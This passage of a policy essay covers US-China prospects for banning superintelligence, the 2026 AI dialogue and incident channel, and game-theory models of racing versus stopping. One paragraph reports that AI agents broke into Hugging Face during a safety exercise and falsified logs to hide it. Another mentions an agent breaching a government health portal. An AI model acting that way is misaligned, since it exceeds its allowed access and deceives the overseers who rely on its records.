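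Local officials are another weak point, because Beijing rewards them for growth and investment. Early in China's 2013–2017 plan against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province with a prize AI laboratory might protect it in the same way. According to the study, there would also be little resistance to cheating inside Chinese technology companies, where oversight boards tend to be weak. A laboratory might train several smaller models, each below the legal limit, and then merge them.

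China could therefore break a ban even if no one in Beijing had decided to. This makes the commitment problem worse, because if American intelligence agencies found an unregistered cluster in a Chinese province, they would struggle to tell a corrupt local deal from a secret national programme. Washington might leave the ban in either case.

The study's last objection is that China's leaders could later decide to leave the ban. China has more reason to comply while it struggles to make advanced chips at scale and wants access to foreign ones, but it would lose less by leaving as its own industry improves. The United States similarly left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after missile defence became a higher priority.

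The study does not conclude from this that a treaty with China is impossible. It suggests that a regulator need not be independent if it is competent and outsiders can check its work. China's civil nuclear industry already operates roughly this way, with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Party committees inside technology companies could also help if the leadership wanted the ban to work. The study also suggests that the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle than China.

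MIRI's draft avoids some of these problems. Its joint American and Chinese inspections make it depend less on an honest local regulator, and its monitoring of chip factories could keep China from secretly building up its own supply of chips. But for any of this to work, China would first have to find the chip clusters on its territory, and much of the searching would fall to the local officials who, according to the study, can be trusted least.

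## The case that they would accept only limited agreements

Someone who expects China to refuse a ban, or cheat on one, can still expect it to sign smaller agreements. On this middle view, the United States and China will agree to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and keep powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals, but neither will stop developing powerful AI.

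A country can keep all of these promises while training ever larger models, so it gives up little in the race. They also require less trust than a ban. If China failed to report an incident, the United States would be roughly where it was before the agreement, whereas it might fall behind for good if China secretly broke a ban. And both governments would suffer if an AI agent shut down hospitals or helped a terrorist group make a biological weapon, no matter which country was ahead.

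The talks between the two countries since 2024 fit this view well, but they can't settle the matter because neither side appears to have proposed a ban.

### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced little, but that November Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the autumn 2026 summits, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Lima statement set no limit on AI development and gave neither side a way to check on the other.

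The Geneva channel did not continue after the US presidency changed hands. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing. Diplomats and White House officials ran the talks, and no institution on either side had both technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them.

Trump and Xi revived the idea of a government dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced that they had agreed to set one up, but Washington issued no matching statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described its purpose narrowly, as stopping powerful models from reaching non-state actors. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* contrasts this with the broader language of China's ambassador, Xie Feng, who wanted the two countries to "check brakes before setting off".

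Several Chinese scholars quoted in the same article favoured limited cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested exchanges on safety testing, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the Lima statement to other nuclear powers and work out detailed rules for applying it, but thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not let the United States bring it "passively" under rules that Washington had written alone.

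None of these scholars speaks for the government or was commenting on a ban on superintelligence. MIRI's draft would partly meet Cai's objection, since it gives China the same veto as the United States. Sun's remark is harder to answer. He supports cooperation but thinks governments won't keep AI out of nuclear command entirely, so he would probably be at least as doubtful that they would stop developing it.

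### The September agreement

Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent then told CNBC that he hoped for a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報.

The White House published the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The two countries would hold a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November, and open a communication channel for SI incidents. The White House added that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term for the technology.

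The Chinese version of the agreement has nearly the same content under a different name. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese business publication, summarises the agreement as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI-related incidents, using the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout. Despite its American name, the dialogue is not specifically about ASI, and neither version, as reported, commits anyone to limit development.

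China's account of the leaders' conversation emphasized how people use AI. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the technology's misuse and abuse.

Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear when either government would use it or what each would have to disclose.

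### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

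Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Communist Party newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". China's official account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

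The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said, more narrowly, that no *major* military operation should begin without human involvement, which would leave a lot of room for autonomous weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If the understanding holds, it is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the public evidence for it is mostly Bessent's description on television.

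Trump told reporters that same day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports the phrase but gives no details of them. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He may have meant the military understanding, the incident channel or something still under discussion. At the same press conference he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", and nothing he said in public suggests a limit on training.

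Bessent saw no conflict between the safety talks and the race. He argues in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to it, but Xi still met Trump and discussed AI safety with him. If the middle view is right, we would expect this kind of limited cooperation to continue while each side tries to outdo the other.

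The leaders' meeting was separate from the next round of the AI dialogue. Taiwan's UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed that round for 27 November, as part of their regular trade consultations. On 24 November, Caixin still listed it as due that month. No outcome appears to be public.

### What would trigger a warning

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed to build, and its value will depend on what they decide to report. Specialists who spoke to VOA before the November meetings had different incidents in mind.

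Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Such breaches had already happened elsewhere. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise that summer and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings set a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach the two leaders.

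The choice of threshold affects which loss-of-control incidents governments would have to report. Under Triolo's threshold, a government would have to report an escaped agent that had entered the other country's systems, even if it did no damage, while under Chan's it might say nothing until someone was hurt. An AI that deceived its developers but never left the laboratory might not meet either threshold, although people worried about superintelligence would want to know about it.

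Triolo added that neither government could report incidents it did not know about. Each would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to disclose serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

Some people in China want firmer rules than a hotline. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, draws on conversations with people involved in the talks. It proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a party that fails to report. Penalties for failing to report would go well beyond anything in the September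 announcement, but both countries would still be free to build whatever they liked.

### Missing institutions

Even these modest plans need officials who can carry them out. Asia Society argues that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", in which experts on advanced models have little power over them and decision-makers lack the technical knowledge.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows the most about testing models, but it relies on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a release. In April 2026, the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days over his past work at Anthropic. In June, administration officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out a new executive order.

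China has no exact counterpart. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of research institutes that does no model testing itself, though several of its members do. The Foreign Ministry can negotiate abroad, but it lacks the rank to direct the internet regulator, the economic planners or the army.

Asia Society therefore expects a process of at least one to two years that produces several narrow measures rather than a single arms control treaty. The first measures would probably address the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biology. Loss of control and self-improving AI systems would be covered only "in the most optimistic scenario".

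Nuclear and biological misuse may be among the easier narrow topics to agree on, because neither China nor the United States wants third parties to gain those capabilities, and American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for such risks since April 2024. Cyberattacks are a harder topic because the United States accuses China of hacking its infrastructure and stealing its technology. Joint safety testing could also raise suspicion. Chinese researchers say they cannot properly assess a model without access to it, and in Washington that can sound like a request for American secrets.

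A ban would face the same difficulties on a larger scale, since every member would need a capable agency to enforce it at home. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban could start quickly, but a weaker reason to think one could never start, because governments often build institutions after deciding they need them. Asia Society itself points out that nuclear regulators were created after nuclear technology.

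### Would small steps lead to a ban?

MIRI's researchers hope that limited agreements would be a first step. Appendix C of their draft agreement describes a staged route to the full treaty, starting with hotlines, notices and pledges.

Early measures could make later ones easier in practical ways. Before a government can give notice of a large training run, it has to learn what its companies are training and count the FLOP in the same way as its rival. MIRI's treaty would require the same information, along with inspectors and a limit. Governments that had begun to account for their chips would also have part of the register that the treaty requires.

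Small steps might also change what leaders believe. McGuire expects China to reject serious limits, but he told the panel covered by VOA that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI. The Chinese post on the November agenda argues that without incident reports, there are no recorded cases from which to learn how the risks develop. Regular reports of incidents at a rival's laboratories might frighten leaders more than a book or a treaty proposal would.

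The main objection is that a government can take the early steps and then stop. A hotline requires almost no sacrifice, and most of the sacrifice in the staged route comes at the end, when each country has to give up developing better AI. Whether the early steps make that last one more likely depends on why the two countries are racing. In an assurance game, each would stop if it were confident the other would too, and habits of reporting and inspection could build that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would gain by continuing even if the other stopped, so more confidence would not help, and a government might even find it easier to exploit a rival that trusted it.

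The record so far gives only modest support to the staged route, which depends on talks leading to governance. Since 2024 the topics have widened from nuclear weapons to military decisions generally, dangerous incidents and perhaps model testing. But no step has yet required either country to declare a chip or delay a training run. Some American officials also reject global governance as a goal. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September deal that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in line with Trump's opposition to global regulation of AI.

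Even Bourgon's suggested first step, an agreement on dangerous downloadable models, may run into trouble. The proposal resembles Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. But Cai, the Fudan scholar, has cautioned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, and Bessent has complained that the foreign models now spreading are mostly Chinese. Beijing could therefore see a rule against dangerous open models as directed at Chinese companies.

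Speed is another problem. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not sign a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles until 1987. Bourgon doubts that even 10 or 20 years are available for AI. A staged route would have to move much faster than the Cold War one did, presumably after some incident had made both governments far more afraid.

### Deterrence without a treaty

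If governments won't sign a ban, they might still stop one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now chief AI officer at Meta, whose data centres would be among those threatened.

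Suppose the United States made an all-out attempt to build superintelligence. It could dominate China if it kept control of the system, and the system could destroy everyone, including China, if it did not. Either way, Beijing would have a strong reason to intervene, first with espionage and covert cyberattacks on the project and, if those failed, with physical attacks on its data centres. American leaders who expected this would see little point in trying, and the same reasoning would deter China from making its own attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

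Deterrence requires less of governments than a ban does, since they don't have to sign anything or admit inspectors. Leaders also don't have to believe that superintelligence would kill its builder, because fear that a rival might succeed is enough. Aschenbrenner expects that fear to make governments race, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to use it to restrain them.

The chief difficulty with deterrence is knowing when to act, which AI Frontiers called the "observability problem" in the title of its critique. Spies and satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't easily tell how close the researchers inside are to superintelligence, and an advance in algorithms may leave no visible trace. A government could attack on a false alarm or wait until it was too late. A ban faces the same problem of breakout time, but states relying on deterrence have to solve it without declared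 facilities, chip registers or resident inspectors.

The rivals would also need to know which projects would provoke an attack, and no treaty would specify this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that something like mutual deterrence already existed in 2025, yet American companies openly pursue superintelligence, and there is no public evidence that China has sabotaged their training runs. Perhaps no project has come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack. In that case, the companies can keep advancing, though neither they nor their government knows at what point China would attack.

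Threats of sabotage would probably work better alongside a treaty than in place of one, because inspectors could supply much of the information that spies would miss. MIRI's draft treaty combines the two approaches by keeping force as a last resort.

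## How a leader's estimate of the danger changes the choice

Whether small agreements could grow into a ban, and whether the ban would last, depends on what each government would do if it expected its rival to stop trying to build superintelligence. That choice depends on how dangerous the government's own leaders think superintelligence is. The example below shows how, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

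### Two states and two choices

Two rival states each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to stop or to race for ASI. Each values a ban that both obey at 0. Building ASI first and keeping control of it is worth +10, and seeing the rival do so is worth −10. A catastrophe is worth −100 to both. The chance that ASI is catastrophic, whoever builds it, is p. If both race, each wins half the time. A state's average payoffs are then:

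| What happens | Average payoff | If p = 5% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival stops | 10(1 − p) − 100p | 4.5 | −12 |
| It stops, the rival races | −10(1 − p) − 100p | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −100p | −5 | −20 |

If the rival stops, racing has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 100p, where p is the leader's estimate of the danger. This is better than the ban's value of 0 only if p is below 10/110, or about 9%. A leader who puts the danger at 5% would expect to gain by racing, while one who puts it at 20% would expect to lose.

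If the rival races, a state that stops gives up its chance of winning without reducing the danger, because the rival's ASI is as dangerous as its own would be. Racing beats stopping by 10(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is less than 1.

If leaders estimate the danger at below 9%, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the better choice for each whatever its rival does. Above 9%, racing is better only if the rival races too, which makes the situation an assurance game.

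Leaders who fear the danger enough will therefore keep to a ban if they expect their rivals to, but fear alone does not produce a ban. Two leaders who both put the danger at 20% would go on racing if each expected the other to race, and neither would be making a mistake. MIRI is right that persuading leaders of the danger can change what they want to do, but each would still need good reason to think the other had stopped. Sceptics are right to insist on this, but wrong if they think a country always gains by cheating. If a state's leader put the danger above the threshold and was sure its rival was complying, the state would only hurt itself by breaking the ban.

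In the example, a state does better to stop if it thinks the chance that its rival will stop is above (1 − p)/10p. This threshold is 90% when p is 10%, 40% when p is 20%, and 10% when p is 50%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the same argument in general terms. The worse a race looks compared with mutual restraint, the less confidence each side needs that the other will stop, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

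Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for ASI because a project would need enormous data centres that look different from ordinary civilian computing. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less hardware.

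### The 95-to-5 gamble

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state might risk a 5% chance of killing everyone for a 95% chance of wealth and power. They do not expect a state to take that gamble if death were nearly certain.

The example supports them on this. For a leader who puts the danger at 5%, breaking a ban that the rival obeys is worth 4.5. At 99%, it is worth −98.9, and no sane government would do it. If the rival were racing anyway, a leader at 99% would expect −99 from racing too and −99.1 from stopping, which are nearly the same. Such a leader would mostly want to stop the rival, but the example doesn't include that option.

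Even two leaders who see 95-to-5 odds might well sign a ban, because both would prefer a working ban, worth 0, to a race, worth −5. Each would then be tempted to cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares want a coalition of frightened powers to change such leaders' incentives. If punishment were certain, it would have to reduce the cheat's payoff by more than 4.5 to remove the temptation. If the coalition caught only half of all cheats, the reduction would have to be more than 9.

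Many governments might fall between these extremes. The 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts is just above the threshold in the example. A leader who accepted that estimate would be in a fragile assurance game, since they would lose slightly by cheating on a ban but would need to be 90% sure that the rival would stop before stopping themselves.

### Changing the payoffs

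The 9% threshold depends heavily on the invented payoffs. If a catastrophe is worth −50 instead of −100, the threshold rises to 10/60, or about 17%, and a leader who puts the risk at 10% faces a prisoner's dilemma again. The threshold also rises if a leader expects the ban itself to have drawbacks. If the ban were worth −3, for example, the threshold would be about 12%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum essay, uses almost the same set-up and gives the general rule. If W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and a ban is worth 0, the threshold is

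*W / (W + D).*

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The essay replies to a social media post in which Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence does not carry over to AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but if safety advocates are right, building a superintelligence is the same as firing it, so the loser cannot retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. By the rule above, the threshold is that high only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. But Ash's worry that a rival could build superintelligence in secret remains, and the essay accepts that verification is the hard part.

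A leader might not think that a catastrophe is much worse than winning is good. One reader of the essay commented that someone in power might hope ASI would let them live more or less forever. If that hope made winning worth +100, the threshold would be 50%.

The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, even though much of the case for racing rests on this. The fear of losing does affect how much confidence a state needs to stop. Suppose a leader thinks that domination by the rival would be as bad as extinction, so that losing is worth −100. The threshold stays at 9%, but at p = 20% the confidence needed rises from 40% to about 79%. Warnings about what Beijing or Washington would do with ASI may therefore make a ban harder to reach even when they don't change anyone's estimate of the danger.

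In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI. It considers a Chinese ASI equally bad whether or not China keeps control of it. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10%, that government would hold back.

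Katzke and Futerman still conclude that the great powers should prefer restraint, because racing has dangers besides loss of control. If ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing, rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished. Such an advantage would also probably require a sudden leap in ability, leaving little time to learn how to control the system. And whoever controlled it would have power over their own country as well as its enemies. Katzke and Futerman make this last point about American democracy, but a Communist Party leader might also worry about who inside China would control it.

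These conclusions depend on the assumptions that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, that governments know this, and that governments put survival first. The paper is a reply to people who want to race for those reasons, and it applies less to a government that expects AI to improve gradually and mainly wants economic growth.

### Leaders who disagree

Suppose the leaders disagree about the danger, with the American president putting it at 20% and China's leader at 5%. The Chinese leader would race whatever the United States did. The president would foresee this and race too, expecting −20 from racing and −28 from stopping. Both would also race if their estimates were swapped. Convincing only one leader of the danger is therefore not enough to prevent a race unless somebody can punish the other for cheating.

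Even if both leaders are convinced of the danger, they may not stop. If both put the danger at 20%, each will stop only if they think there is at least a 40% chance that the other will too. A US president who thought China's leader was probably unworried might put that chance below 40%, and China's leader might reason the same way about the president. Both would then race, although each would have stopped if they had known what the other believed.

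Leaders could tell each other how dangerous they think superintelligence is, but such statements are easy to fake. A leader who privately puts the danger at 5% has a strong incentive to sound alarmed, because that might persuade the rival to stop while the leader's own country continues. Speeches about loss of control are therefore weaker evidence than actions that would put an insincere government at a disadvantage, such as admitting inspectors or delaying a valuable project.

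### When racing makes AI more dangerous

The example also assumed that p is the same however many states race. In practice, competitors may skip precautions to move faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was.

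Suppose nobody knows how skilled anyone is, each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, and a team could make up for the largest possible gap in skill by dropping all its precautions. Under these assumptions, the model gives a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams instead see losing as halfway between success and disaster, the chance falls to zero, because neither gains enough from winning to justify the risk.

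If the two hostile teams learn how skilled they are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. A treaty could reveal similar information. Inspections would show each side whether the other was complying, as an assurance game requires, but a chip register would also show how capable the other was. If the treaty then collapsed, the race that followed might be more dangerous than one between rivals who knew less.

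Armstrong and colleagues did not model a ban. In their model, even the most careful team keeps building, and no team prefers disaster to a rival's victory. But their idea can be added to the payoff example by supposing that a state racing alone would keep the danger at 5%, while two states racing would push it to 20%. A state whose rival was racing would then get −20 by racing too and −14.5 by stopping, so it should stop. But if it expected the rival to stop, it could get 4.5 by racing.

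Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each state would try to convince the other that it would never back down, and if neither backed down, both would get the worst outcome. The extra danger makes a ban more valuable, but each state would still be tempted to break it. Leaders who feared domination as much as extinction would not back down.

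### Newer models

Recent models reach different conclusions, largely because they give states different options. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, let two countries choose between a normal pace of development and a faster, riskier one. One of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most or all economically and militarily important thinking. Let A be the value of getting there first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that the slower country wins against a faster one, and c the cost to both if either speeds up. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if

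*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.*

For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%, the left side is 18. Both countries speed up if they think the shared cost is below 18, and can agree to go slower if they think it is higher. But the best available outcome is for both to keep developing AGI at the normal pace, so the model supports a ban only indirectly.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one builds AGI, so a country that sped up could face retaliation later. Restraint is easier to sustain when steady progress brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. This is a reason to agree early, since the threat of later retaliation is unlikely to deter a country that expects to win next year. However, leaders may not be frightened until AGI is much closer.

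In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), repeated play instead makes the rivalry between the United States and China worse. The analysis starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries sabotage each other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first also worsen the rivalry. Cooperation to stop the technology from spreading becomes possible when Root adds existential risks that build up over time.

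*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a moratorium is one of the choices. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The model assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and zero risk if the winner paused, and it varies how bad a catastrophe would be.

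This model assumes that a pause only slows a state down, and that even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds ASI with no risk. These assumptions make pausing more attractive than in the payoff example, because a state that pauses while its rival races might still win safely. If both leaders think the danger is great enough, each pauses whatever the other does. MIRI's draft, however, has no end date, and nobody can promise that the safety problem will be solved.

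The formulas in the paper's appendix show how much two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race must fear a catastrophe before their choices change. At the low level of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues use for "informed enemies", both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game. Above 8.9 times, both pause.

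The thresholds for pausing change if one state is far enough ahead to win the race 88% of the time when both make the same choice. The front-runner pauses, whatever its rival does, once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The state behind keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6, because it sees a chance to overtake a rival that pauses. If China is behind, its leaders may keep to a moratorium only if they fear a catastrophe considerably more than American leaders do.

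Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' fear of losing control is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence is mostly open letters from 2023, American opinion polls, and the safety institutes and summits of 2023 and 2024. This is reasonable evidence of growing concern in the West, but it doesn't help much in judging how Beijing sees the danger.

### Real leaders

None of these models is evidence of what Xi or Trump believes, because the modeller supplies the estimate of danger. A leader may never have formed such an estimate, and one who has may not decide by multiplying it by a payoff. Some people treat a 5% chance of disaster as zero, and others refuse to accept it whatever the benefit.

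A government's choice also depends on the interests of the people within it and what they tell each other. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces an election every four years and may favour short-term policies that go against the country's long-term interest. Leaders also care about keeping power, and one who expected to lose office if the rival won might count that as a catastrophe in itself. Advisers might hide bad news about a favoured project, leaving the leader with a lower estimate of the danger than the engineers have.

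Most of the models also leave out many of the options governments have, such as sabotaging a rival, signing a partial deal or testing the other side with a small concession. They are more useful for checking arguments than for forecasting. They show that the claim "each country must race because the other will" can be true even when leaders are badly frightened, but stops being true if those leaders come to trust that the other side has stopped.

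## What Chinese leaders and officials have said about controlling AI

Chinese officials have talked publicly about keeping AI under human control since at least 2023. Over the past three years, their statements have become more specific and have come from more senior figures, from an ambassador up to President Xi. None of them appears to have asked anyone to stop or even slow the development of more powerful AI.

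MIRI interprets the statements as signs that China wants to coordinate against the danger. But a government that mainly wanted looser American export controls, more influence in developing countries and firm control over its own society might say the same things. The speaker, the audience and the Chinese government's actions at home therefore matter when interpreting the statements.

### From an ambassador to the premier

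In July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said the technology must not turn into a "runaway wild horse", in a speech quoted in MIRI's memo on China. He wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". China Daily (2023) reports that he also opposed "exclusive clubs" and decoupling, which China often complains about in response to American technology restrictions.

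Zhang seems to have meant a stop button as a way to switch off an AI system that already exists. He mentioned it alongside testing AI throughout its life cycle and preventing machines from killing on their own. A stop button would fall short of a ban, because a country could keep training larger models and promise one for each.

That October the Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had proposed. In the passage MIRI quotes, the ministry supports UN discussions on setting up "an international institution to govern AI". Such an institution would be more ambitious than a hotline, but the ministry proposed only that it coordinate work on AI development, security and governance. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which about thirty governments, including the US, called for international cooperation on AI risks.

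Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, put more weight on who would make the rules. He told the Security Council in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI (Minlu Zhang, 2024, *China's envoy*).

A month later, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, it would result in a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He offered China's help in writing "robust rules" under the UN. No other senior Chinese official has come as close to describing the race itself as the danger. But in the quoted passage he didn't say what the rules would forbid, and by "reckless competition" he may have meant American chip controls as much as training runs.

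In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Communist Party, told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that he wanted a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". The Foreign Ministry's Action Plan, issued at the same time, called for a widely recognised safety framework. In September, deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu welcomed the UN's new dialogue and scientific panel on AI as a significant step forward (Ma 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*), though neither body can restrict what a country builds.

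### Technical committees were more explicit

The most detailed official Chinese writing on losing control of AI comes from TC260, the national committee that sets cybersecurity standards. It works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024.

The first edition did not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The second edition, in 2025, added the possibility of a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, along with a principle of "preventing loss of control". Both descriptions come from *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the new principle was meant to guard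 against threats to human survival and development.

It is less clear how far up the hierarchy these views are held. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second edition as a guide to the thinking of China's technical experts and policy advisers. These people inform the leadership but do not make its decisions.

People close to the government used similar language in 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, argued that losing control of AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial emergencies, and that only China and the United States could lead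 the world towards effective governance.

### Xi in Shanghai

Xi attended the Shanghai conference for the first time on 17 July 2026 (DW) and gave the opening address, published in full as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

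When MIRI first published its memo that month, it introduced this last line by saying that Xi had "warned that AI could escape human control". MIRI removed those words from the October version. The shorter description is fairer, because Xi asked for measures against losing control without saying how likely that was or how much harm it would do.

Xi also did not sound like someone who wanted to slow down. He described AI as a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability", whereas Zhang Jun had worried about it becoming a runaway horse. Xi called the technology a rare historic opportunity and said that China's core smart-economy industries were already worth at least a trillion yuan.

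President Xi's phrases carry great weight because Chinese officials repeat them. TC260's third framework, published two months later, reproduces his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word. This makes loss of control a safe subject for officials to raise. But their later statements are not independent evidence of worry, since many of them may just follow Xi's speech.

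### Two answers in two days

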